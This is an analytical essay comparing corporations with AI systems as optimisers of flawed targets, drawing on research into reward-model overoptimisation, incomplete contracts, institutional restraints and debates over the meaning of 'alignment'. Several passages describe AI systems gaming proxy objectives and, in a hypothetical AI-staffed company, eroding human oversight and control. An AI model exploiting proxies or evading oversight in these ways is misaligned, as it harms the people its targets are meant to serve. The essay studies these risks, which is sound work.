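True value is highest at an effort of 100. Up to that point, output and value rise together, so a manager who sees only output has no reason to doubt the target. At 400, output is double its level at 100 but value has fallen to zero, and at 900 callers would be better off without the call centre.

An AI system that answered the calls could have the same curve but go much further along it. If human staff start to resign at an effort of 150, the centre cannot go past that point, where the true value is about 4.7, close to the best possible. A system with no such limit might reach 10,000, where output is 100 and true value is −400. A company's history with a proxy may therefore show that the curve turns down, but is poor evidence of what happens far beyond the point where companies stop.

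Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this shape in AI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are programs that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. A language model then generated *n* answers to each prompt, and a small reward model selected the one it scored highest.

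As *n* grew, the large model's score for the winning answer followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). The variable *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. With α = 1, β = 1/20 and *x* for the divergence, this is the formula for true value in the call centre. The researchers settled on the general formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

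Random noise in a proxy would not normally cause this downturn. If the score is the true value plus unrelated random error, and both follow a bell curve, then a high score is partly luck. When the two vary equally, half of any gain in score is real on average, and selecting for even higher scores never makes the true value worse on average. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so their proxies must have had some other fault, or noise with more extreme values. The distinction matters for institutions too, since an exam with careless marking gives some places to lucky candidates, which is a smaller problem than an exam that rewards cramming at the expense of learning.

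*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one such fault, turning Russell's remark about neglected variables into a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

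An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero, or below zero if possible. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if no attribute can increase without limit while total value stays above some fixed level, and if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

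The optimiser in the proof could be a company as well as a machine. But the proof assumes that the optimiser keeps going until its score is as high as possible, and few companies come close to that. In the same model, the person can do better by changing the objective at regular intervals as conditions change. Companies already do something like this when a board notices that a bonus scheme has gone wrong and rewrites it.

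Better information about what people want moves the safe stopping point outwards, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Doubling the gain that the data can support therefore means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and again had a large model stand in for people, fitted the formula closely. A company that surveys more customers may face similar diminishing returns, but nobody can test this by rerunning a company thousands of times.

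### Contracts with gaps

In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield used an idea from economics to explain why people hand over incomplete objectives. An employer cannot write a contract that covers everything that might happen, partly because thinking of every case would cost too much and partly because a court could not check some of the terms. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The designer of an AI system's reward is in much the same position, since some things that matter are hard to measure and others do not occur to anyone until the system has failed to account for them.

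Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point was that most incomplete contracts still work because culture and law supply the missing terms. Suppose a cleaning contract requires clear desks by morning and does not mention the papers on them. A cleaner knows not to throw the papers away, and if one did, a judge would not accept that the contract allowed it. An AI system rewarded for clear desks may have neither that background knowledge nor any reason to care about a judge's ruling. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers work out how people use culture and law to fill the gaps in contracts, and build AI systems that can do the same.

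Not knowing the unwritten terms has become less of a problem since 2018, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A current model could explain why the papers should stay. But a system can know about an unwritten term without giving it any weight. Company lawyers are often in this position. They understand what the other side took a contract to mean, and their client may still pay them to find a gap in it.

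### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

An employer and a cleaner are both parties to their contract, but most complaints about institutions come from third parties. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls these two cases direct and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

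They describe two versions of a story in which Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first, Mark is dismayed, because he had not thought about his users' politics when he chose the goal. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he learns about the polarisation and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what its operator wanted but harmed other people. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions. Better methods for specifying goals would help Mark in the first version, but only law or public pressure is likely to change what he does in the second.

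People who say that a company has an alignment problem usually mean that it resembles the second Mark. Wiblin's objection to Christian about climate change rested on this distinction. Companies can also fail in the first way. Executives who enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense are an ordinary principal–agent problem, and this kind of failure is closest to the narrow sense of "alignment problem".

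Economists usually take an employee's goals as given and look for incentives, while AI designers try to choose the system's goals. Korinek and Balwit thought this difference was smaller than it looks. Parents, religions and military leaders try to change what people want, and programmers often have to work around old software they cannot rewrite.

Korinek and Balwit also limit what counts as misalignment. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can combine everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking unless it lets a single person dictate the answer. They therefore require only that a system respect the choices on which society broadly agrees, such as saving lives. The system may still harm some people. A firm that uses AI to take customers from a competitor hurts the competitor, but most societies allow this because consumers gain. By this standard, pursuing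 profit does not by itself make a company misaligned, and critics have to show that the company violates something on which people agree.

### What holds an institution back

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how well a corporation fits the description of a superintelligent agent. He accepted that it is roughly an agent, since it makes decisions and acts to achieve goals, and that it has general intelligence, since it can use its staff's intelligence. But he thought it was only partly superintelligent. Kuipers (2012) had earlier gone further. He considered the risk from intelligent robots very small and wrote that we already share the world with artificial agents in the form of corporations.

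AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, reaches a similar answer using Bostrom's three types of superintelligence, which are superior in speed, collective ability or quality of thought. Corporations come closest to the collective type. They can design an entire phone or run thousands of cafés at once, because those jobs divide into pieces that one person can manage. They lack superhuman speed, since no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack superhuman quality of thought, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. A reader objected that ordinary minds might imitate a greater one if they were organised cleverly enough. That may be possible in principle, but companies have had strong reasons to try and have not obviously succeeded.

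Miles refined the point about speed by separating throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, from latency, the delay before a response. A disk sent by post can deliver more data per day than a slow internet connection, though the first bit takes days to arrive. Companies, like the disk, get through a great deal of work, but they cannot react faster than the people in them. Miles thought this was a big part of why governments can control them. Wiener had worried about machines because they can react faster than people.

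To examine quality, Miles simulated a team that collects a suggestion from each member and keeps the best. If suggestions have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best from 100 people will average about 150, and the best from 1,000 people only about 165. Gao and colleagues used a similar method, in which a language model wrote *n* answers and a reward model chose one. With this method, the distance along the curve grows with the logarithm of *n*, so a company that searches this way has to square the number of suggestions to go roughly twice as far.

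Miles thought even that was optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert commentators but more or less won the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had proposed that move, the managers would almost certainly have said no.

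Experiments on small groups give some support to the idea that adding people helps only up to a point. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, lists several in which groups did better than individuals. But a 1938 study found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords and no better at composing them, and in a 1952 study four people did no better than two at a game like twenty questions. These experiments used puzzles, so they show little about a firm with 100,000 employees and decades of practice.

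The people in an institution also restrain what it does. They can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and they are exposed to the same harms as everyone else. This restraint often fails. Both AI companies in Couldry's opening example carried on after the resignations. But it sets some limit, since an institution cannot survive if it destroys the people who work in it.

Law is a further restraint, and Korinek and Balwit explain why companies need it more than individuals do. Neighbours' disapproval can restrain a person directly, but it affects a corporation only through its people, so governments add fines, taxes and prohibitions. These work because a company has money to lose and directors who can go to prison, and an AI system has neither. But a company's legal status also lets it own property, sue its critics and lobby for rules that favour it, none of which an AI system can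 do in its own name. Software is also easier to inspect in some respects, and Korinek and Balwit note that testing a loan algorithm for bias is easier than establishing whether a bank's loan officers are biased.

To open a second office, a company has to hire and train people for it. An AI system can run on as many computers as its operator can pay for, and every copy starts with the skills of the first. AI Impacts argued that this difference matters for control because people have no division between software and hardware. Confining a person's body also confines their mind, but confining a computer doesn't necessarily confine the program running on it.

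Finally, institutions rarely pursue one coherent goal. Departments compete for budgets, and managers look after their own careers. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey pointed out that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had noticed years before. The outsiders saw a better way for the company to make money than it had found, whereas hardly anyone can improve on a modern chess program's moves.

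But a company can be very effective at something that nobody in it planned. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a gym chain that depends on income from members who have stopped coming. Its staff keep adjusting the telephone menu, keeping changes that reduce cancellations and reversing those that increase them, until cancelling is very hard even though no one designed it to be. Another participant replied that plenty of executives would make cancelling hard on purpose, and do it faster. Either way, competing goals make a company bad at long-range strategy but do little to protect its customers from practices it finds through trial and error.

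### The argument over Chiang's essay

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and AI systems are both optimisers and that either might know what people value and not care. He wrote that Facebook "knows" people enjoy seeing their friends offline, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge.

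He objected to treating the resemblance as evidence against AI risk. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that black holes exist. He thought Chiang's argument was worse because corporations and AI work in similar ways, rather than just sharing a name. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but it would be bizarre to conclude that engineers will never build one because stars are the real fusion plants.

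Alexander also doubted that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines. He compared people who make this diagnosis to amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also said that the fear of AI began with Bostrom in Oxford and with Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley, and that the technology industry took an interest later.

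Some of Alexander's readers thought he had attacked an argument that Chiang never made. One, writing as komponisto, said that Chiang was writing about capitalism and claimed only that it is dangerous for the sort of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, Chiang's essay contains no forecast about AI, and people can worry about both capitalism and AI.

This defence is only half right. Chiang did care most about market power, but he also wrote, "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division." Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* quotes that line and objects that the essay never settles whether AI is a problem. Chiang traced the fear to corporate power and spent the rest of the essay arguing that this power was real, but telling people not to worry about an AI laboratory requires some evidence about AI. Another of Alexander's readers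 did find a reason about AI in the essay, which was that "superintelligence" is so vague that it could just as well mean a benevolent genie or a mathematician lost in abstract proofs. Someone replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be rash to assume that most of them are safe.

Katja Grace used the comparison more carefully, to test the argument for AI risk rather than the motives of the people who make it. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she replaced "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them goals that fully match human ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the argument's logic, they should take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to do that. So either the argument is wrong,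 or it depends on a way in which AI systems will differ from corporations, such as being more intelligent, having more coherent goals or having no human members. Anyone who makes the argument should name that difference and show that it matters.

Corporations may also be the wrong institutions on which to test the argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some companies might keep nuclear weapons too, if governments allowed it. Corporations may look harmless partly because more powerful governments keep them in check, and an AI system that became the strongest actor would have no such check. The reply leaves open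 whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument.

### When software replaces the staff

Miles set aside companies that use AI to keep his question simple. Two years before he answered Chiang, Alexander had considered a more extreme case, in which corporations themselves are automated. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he pictured an economy like a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources. He admitted that he had probably gone too far.

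AI companies have the most direct reason to try a version of this, as the 2026 warning about self-improving AI from OpenAI's chief scientist suggests. If OpenAI handed its research to a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), it would keep its name, investors and legal status, but in several ways it would become more like the advanced AI system in the comparison.

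If AI agents replaced human staff, the restraint those staff provide would weaken first. An agent will not resign over a matter of conscience unless its developers have given it something like a conscience, so this safeguard would depend on solving the alignment problem in the narrow sense. Managers would have fewer colleagues to warn them and would find it harder to see what the agents were doing, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to the model.

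Speed would change nearly as fast. Delays would remain wherever a person had to approve something, but a company racing its competitors has a reason to remove those steps. Opening a second research group would require more computers but no recruitment. If all the agents were copies of one model, they might share a fault, whereas human colleagues tend to have different ones. Once an AI system chose between proposals, an idea would not have to look good to a human manager, so the limit Miles described would no longer apply.

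On paper, the law would change least. Courts could still fine the company and imprison its directors. But investigators need witnesses, records that a person can follow, and enough time, and the move to agents would leave them with less of each. Stross's complaint that regulators act too slowly would apply even more strongly.

The effect on coherence is less clear. Copies of one model might pursue a target more consistently than rival departments do, or hundreds of agents with different instructions might get in each other's way. Researchers have begun experimenting with organisations of AI agents, and others have studied "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles.

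A company can treat its customers badly even when every employee tries to serve them, because each sees only part of the work and the harm comes from how the parts fit together. A company of well-aligned AI agents could fail in the same way. On this point the comparison becomes more accurate as AI improves, because it no longer depends on the AI itself being hostile or badly designed.

### Which conclusions the comparison supports

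Companies are good evidence that a capable agent can damage what people value even when it is made up of those same people and they know better. This has already happened, so accepting it doesn't require believing in malicious or conscious machines. Companies are also evidence that people cannot write down everything they want, and that they cope with incomplete objectives by relying on courts, customs and regular revision. The long history of failed bonus schemes is a reason to doubt any plan to give an AI system one fixed target and leave it to work.

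The record of corporations doesn't show how dangerous advanced AI will be. Someone who argues that we will survive AI because we have survived corporations is assuming that an AI system will be about as slow, as hard to copy and as dependent on willing people as a corporation is. Others argue that AI must be destructive because corporations are, which assumes that an AI system's goal will be as bad as a corporation's and that the system will pursue it at least as hard. Evidence for these assumptions has to come from AI systems.

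Remedies for institutions do not automatically work on AI systems either. A fine works because owners want to keep their money, so it can influence an AI company but not the company's model. Revising the target works on both if people can still make the change, but Soares and Fallenstein doubted they could with a highly capable system. AI Impacts asked whether some methods of control keep working as a group becomes more intelligent, or whether all of them rely on limiting how intelligent it gets. The answer would help determine how much AI developers can borrow from the control of institutions.

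## What happens to a term when it covers more things

People can accept that companies differ from AI systems in speed, scale and restraint, and still use "alignment problem" for both. Scholars in several fields have studied what happens when a term is applied to new cases. Political scientists and psychologists have mostly warned about the drawbacks, while sociologists have described loosely defined ideas that helped people work together. The four classic theories are not about AI, and their predictions about "alignment problem" differ depending on who widens the term and how.

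### Covering more by requiring less

In the 1960s political scientists began to compare countries all over the world using terms that came from Western politics. They often made these terms fit by loosening their meanings. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this "conceptual stretching". He distinguished a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing must have to qualify.

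A term can safely cover more cases if people openly drop some of the properties it requires. "Civil service" is useless for studying a society with no formal state. "Administration" requires less, so it applies more widely, and "staff" applies more widely still. Each broader term is less informative but still exact. Stretching happens when people add cases and blur the required properties instead of dropping some, so nobody can tell which still hold. Sartori's example was "village", which misleads when scholars apply it to Indian settlements that lack the cohesion the word normally implies.

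In the narrow sense, an "alignment problem" requires an AI system that is trying to do something other than what its operator intends. A writer can openly extend the term to institutions by replacing the AI system with anything that pursues a target, and the operator with the people the target is supposed to serve. The broader sense is less specific but still definite. It includes an exam that rewards cramming and excludes a hospital that runs out of medicine because it has no money. An economist might reply that this is just the principal–agent problem or Goodhart's law. That may be true, but an idea doesn't have to be new to pass Sartori's test, which is about clarity.

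People rarely make the change so openly. Readers who know the AI debate associate misalignment with systems that hide their faults and resist correction, although neither is part of the definition. A writer who calls a retailer misaligned seldom explains whether the retailer does either.

Sartori also wanted people to be able to say what a term excludes. One school of political scientists had explained politics in terms of "groups" without saying what was not a group, so their theory applied to everything by definition and no observation could count against it. They did much useful fieldwork, but Sartori thought they had relied on their own concrete ideas of a group rather than on the theory.

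"Alignment problem" has the same weakness when people drop the operator without naming a specific replacement. A rent board that pleases tenants annoys landlords, so if "what people want" can mean what anyone wants, every institution always has an alignment problem. Korinek and Balwit avoided this by counting only departures from what society broadly agrees on. Christian's remark that inequality is an alignment problem may not meet their condition, because people disagree about how much inequality is acceptable. Sartori granted that a term without limits can still serve as a chapter heading, and "the alignment problem" has worked very well as a book title.

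### Misaligned only in hindsight

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence raises a similar objection to how people talk about AI itself. Some people call a system "misaligned" when it departs from a specified target, such as its user's instructions, while others mean that it leads to harm. Because nobody can observe an intention directly, people can say after almost any disaster that the result was unintended. Großmann argues that if a bad outcome is enough to prove misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test independently.

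Großmann imagined an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that time, the system could reasonably count as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the same system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Their verdict would also depend on how long they waited before judging. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann wanted people to judge alignment the same way, against a target they fix in advance.

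Purdue Pharma, one of O'Reilly's examples, shows what the rule would mean for a company. O'Reilly's complaint was that Purdue lobbied against warnings. The purpose of a warning is to tell doctors and patients about known risks, which is clear without knowing how the epidemic turned out. Investigators can test the accusation by checking documents from the time to find out what the company knew and what it asked for, and they might find that the accusation is false. The fact that many people became addicted to OxyContin would not be enough to show that Purdue was misaligned, since a careful company might also sell a painkiller that proves more addictive than anyone had realised.

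The result still depends on whose target they choose. Purdue's lobbying was aligned with its owners' wish for profit. So people can call companies misaligned under Großmann's rule, but they have to name the people whose wishes count and show that the company went against those wishes at the time.

The rule is harder to apply to social media. Großmann pointed out that an AI system can change the values by which people later judge it, which he called "performative target shift". If a feed gradually teaches its users to enjoy outrage, they will say in a survey that it gives them what they want. Researchers could ask people about their values before they start using the feed and judge the feed by those answers. But they would then have to count every later change of mind as damage, including changes that the users welcome.

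Großmann cares about institutions as much as O'Reilly does. He argued that a group of individually aligned AI systems can still behave badly, and that a well-behaved group can still harm the society around it. Some researchers have responded by extending the word to "collective alignment". He thought this only moved the problem, because someone would have to establish alignment again at each level. He preferred to describe AI safety as continuous work that includes making institutions more resilient, and he feared that people waiting for a solution to the alignment problem would delay measures they already need. His paper shows that people can study how AI affects institutions without calling the institutions misaligned.

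### New kinds of case and milder ones

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the phrase "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how psychologists' ideas of harm had expanded since the 1970s. In his account, a concept expands horizontally when people apply it to a new kind of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder examples of the same thing. *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (Haidt, 2016) reprints long extracts from Haslam's article.

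In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression against a child that was intentional, repeated, and carried out by someone more powerful. Researchers later extended the term both horizontally, to offices and the internet, and vertically, to acts that happened once, were unintentional, or took place between equals. In some later work, the victim's own perception determines whether bullying occurred. Calling an institution misaligned whenever somebody is unhappy with it applies a similarly loose standard.

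The institutional sense is a horizontal expansion but not obviously a vertical one, since climate change and opioid addiction have done far more damage than the boat-racing program. The vertical expansion has come from people talking about AI. In online debates about the term, one participant complained that industry researchers now say "alignment" when they mean training a model to be more knowledgeable. Another suggested that an image generator is misaligned if it draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers.

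Haidt was more alarmed than Haslam, but he thought horizontal creep was often quite reasonable and blamed vertical creep for most of the trouble. If that is also true of alignment, companies that use the word for routine product improvements are a greater threat to AI safety than critics of capitalism are. But Haidt was writing about free speech at universities. Horizontal creep may also hurt AI safety, because familiar examples from business may make AI seem less urgent.

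Haslam compared successful concepts to successful species, which spread into new habitats. Research on bullying among schoolchildren was successful in the 1970s and 1980s, which may have encouraged workplace researchers to borrow the concept in the 1990s. "Alignment problem" may likewise have spread because it was already successful. This possibility makes the effects of widening the term hard to isolate. If public concern about AI rises as the term widens, the attention AI is getting may be causing both.

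### The "overloaded" term

Many complaints from within AI safety have nothing to do with companies. In 2023 a LessWrong contributor called "AI alignment" a "dangerously overloaded" term because it covered both the narrow and the broad AI sense. The writer proposed "aimability" for the narrow sense and "goalcraft" for choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to the writer's informal Twitter polls split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" meant.

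The post compared this to putting car engine design and satellite navigation in a single academic field. An engineer can improve an engine without knowing where anyone wants to drive. The writer thought that lumping aimability and goalcraft together had harmed goalcraft in particular. Aimability research attracts newcomers because it produces measurable improvements that they can publish. Without a separate word for goalcraft, they may not notice that they have left it out, and somebody unscrupulous may end up deciding what the most powerful AI systems are for.

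If this diagnosis is right, the institutional sense could help. A company that does exactly what its shareholders ask is perfectly aimable, so anyone who calls it misaligned is questioning its goals. The accusation alone doesn't settle whether those goals are right, but it raises the question that, according to the post, people were neglecting.

Another writer, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the field should be called "AI safety" instead of "AI alignment", and its technical part "AI control". In an informal Twitter poll, about 70% of respondents rejected an AI aligned exclusively with utilitarianism, the moral theory the writer found most convincing, even though many of them probably belonged to a community where most people lean towards it. The writer concluded that people do not really want an AI that carries out any one set of values, and that they want to keep control over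 whatever it does. A reader questioned whether "safe" was any clearer, asking if it would describe an AI that was certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people a year.

A third proposal was to keep "alignment" for the narrow sense and call the effort to prevent human extinction "AI existential safety", or "AI x-safety". Using one term for both suggests that alignment is the only way to reduce the danger, although governments might also reduce it by restricting dangerous systems. The proposer recalled that the community had earlier called its work "AI safety", partly to win mainstream acceptance. That worked to some extent, but other people then used the phrase for things like self-driving cars, and the community needed a new one.

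Another participant in the same discussion criticized the broad definition of alignment within AI. They argued that if alignment includes anything that helps AI produce good outcomes, almost everyone in AI can claim to work on it, even those who only make systems more capable. They said people who accept such a definition cannot complain when the term's meaning drifts.

Another participant doubted that any replacement would last. They argued that a term can become mainstream and still reliably mean catastrophe only if the public is already worried about catastrophe. Until then, people will either water it down or ignore it. Even "catastrophic risk" might come to mean dozens of deaths rather than millions. The history of "AI safety" supports this view, because that phrase lost its original meaning for reasons unrelated to the comparison with companies. A field that wants a widely known name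 may have to accept a vague one, whether or not writers on capitalism use it too.

### Cooperation without agreement

Sartori and Großmann both thought that people work better when they share a clear meaning. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a scientific project that succeeded without one, the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, in its early decades. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitats. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve the region's wildlife for posterity and took little interest in theory. Amateur collectors liked camping trips, and trappers wanted to be paid.

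These people cooperated using what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. California was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

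"Alignment problem" could work this way. An AI safety researcher, an expert on biased algorithms and a critic of corporations can all recognise it as a name for a target that has gone wrong, and each can keep a stricter definition for their own work. But people disagree about what the term covers, whereas everyone at the museum agreed where California ended and differed only over what to draw inside it. The term more closely resembles another kind of boundary object that Star and Griesemer described, the "ideal type", such as the concept of a species, which matches no single case exactly and is vague enough for people to adapt.

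The museum also relied on strict methods. Grinnell gave his collectors precise instructions for preserving and labelling animals and required them to record where and when they caught each one. People could follow these rules without agreeing on the purpose of the work. In *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) reviewed two decades of other people's use of the idea of boundary objects and found that much of it had concentrated on flexible meaning and neglected the working arrangements. She also warned that boundary objects are not useful at every scale.

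People who use "alignment problem" to mean different things would therefore also need something like Grinnell's instructions, perhaps a standard form for recording failures, with entries for who set the target, what the system or company did, who suffered, and whether anyone was able to stop it. An engineer and a labour lawyer could both fill it in without agreeing on a definition. The last entry would also distinguish a harmful company from an AI system that nobody can control.

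### Extending a movement's message

Grinnell could attract collectors with money, recognition and a hobby they already enjoyed, but political movements often have to persuade people that a cause concerns them. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork on religious and peace movements, among others, to explain how they do so. A "frame" is the way a person makes sense of events. "Frame alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment, means linking a movement's frame to those of potential supporters.

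In frame extension, a movement takes up concerns that were marginal to its original aim but matter to the people it hopes to recruit. A group that opposes nuclear weapons might add unemployment to its platform, arguing that military spending takes money away from jobs. It may gain members, but some of them will care more about jobs than about nuclear weapons. The group then spends meeting time and money on the new cause, and its founders may feel that it has lost sight of its purpose.

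How an extension affects AI safety depends a lot on who makes it. Vendrov and Nixon were addressing other people concerned about advanced AI when they proposed work on social media feeds, so any time spent on feeds could have been taken from other safety research. Rosenstein and Couldry added AI to existing complaints about the economy. They extended the frame of economic reform, so most of the dilution should fall on that movement, and AI safety may gain an audience while losing little. It could still lose if politicians come to think that people worried about AI want only economic reform. Actual alliances are a better guide than theory to how often this happens.

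### How "bullying" and "mental illness" fared

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), a review from the University of Melbourne, describes an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more frequent. The researchers used software to estimate how broad each word's meaning was, and found that some meanings had broadened. "Addiction", for instance, became less associated with drugs and more associated with behaviours such as gaming. Researchers could study "alignment" in the same way.

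Some findings favour broad concepts. People who counted more conditions as mental illness had more positive attitudes to seeking professional help. In a study of workplace sexism, people with broader ideas of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that the woman had been harmed and deserved compensation, and that the men deserved punishment. They showed no sign of taking the case less seriously. However, these studies compared different people at one time and did not track how anyone's judgments changed as their concept broadened. People who are sensitive to harm may simply be more likely both to define it broadly and to want it punished.

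The evidence also contradicts some confident complaints that a term has widened. Critics had accused psychiatrists of steadily loosening the criteria in their diagnostic manual. A meta-analysis pooled studies that had diagnosed the same patients under successive editions published between 1980 and 2013. It found no general loosening, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had become more inclusive. AI safety researchers who are sure that "alignment" has lost its meaning could likewise be wrong about the general trend, even if they are right about some uses.

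People in AI safety worry most that milder or more familiar problems will crowd out the gravest one. The Melbourne review mentions a similar downside, that severe harm may be trivialised, but as something critics can argue rather than a measured effect. The parallel is also loose, because someone who decides they have a mental illness can go to a doctor, while someone who decides that companies and AI systems share an alignment problem might support AI regulation, support antitrust law or do nothing.

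Sartori's prediction and Star and Griesemer's could both come true, because researchers could lose precision while campaigners gain allies. Neither theory specifies how large either effect would be, or how to weigh clearer research papers against a larger coalition.

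## Experiments and polls on public understanding

Researchers can measure how strongly people react to a phrase by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. No published study appears to have done this with "alignment problem". The closest studies varied which risks people read about or how a text described AI, and they give some idea of how large an effect to expect.

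### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

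The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. A control group read no headlines. The other participants each read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the harm it does now, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

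Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so they added a separate question on each. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. A low adjusted p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, even after accounting for the number of hypotheses tested.

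| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
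| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

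However, rating scales let participants score both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open what it means for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

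People who worry about the institutional sense of "alignment problem" fear the opposite kind of distraction, in which familiar harms draw attention away from loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help test this, because the participants who read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. The article gives regression results only for the existential headlines, but the data are online. The result for immediate harms might differ from the published one, because participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction, and a weaker concern may be easier to displace. However, the headlines were about biased or harmful AI, so the data wouldn't show how people react to hearing a company called misaligned.

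### Changing the wording and changing the message

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing vocabulary in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommender systems. Some read a version that described the software in human terms, and others read the same content without such language. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether safety testing works, and similar topics.

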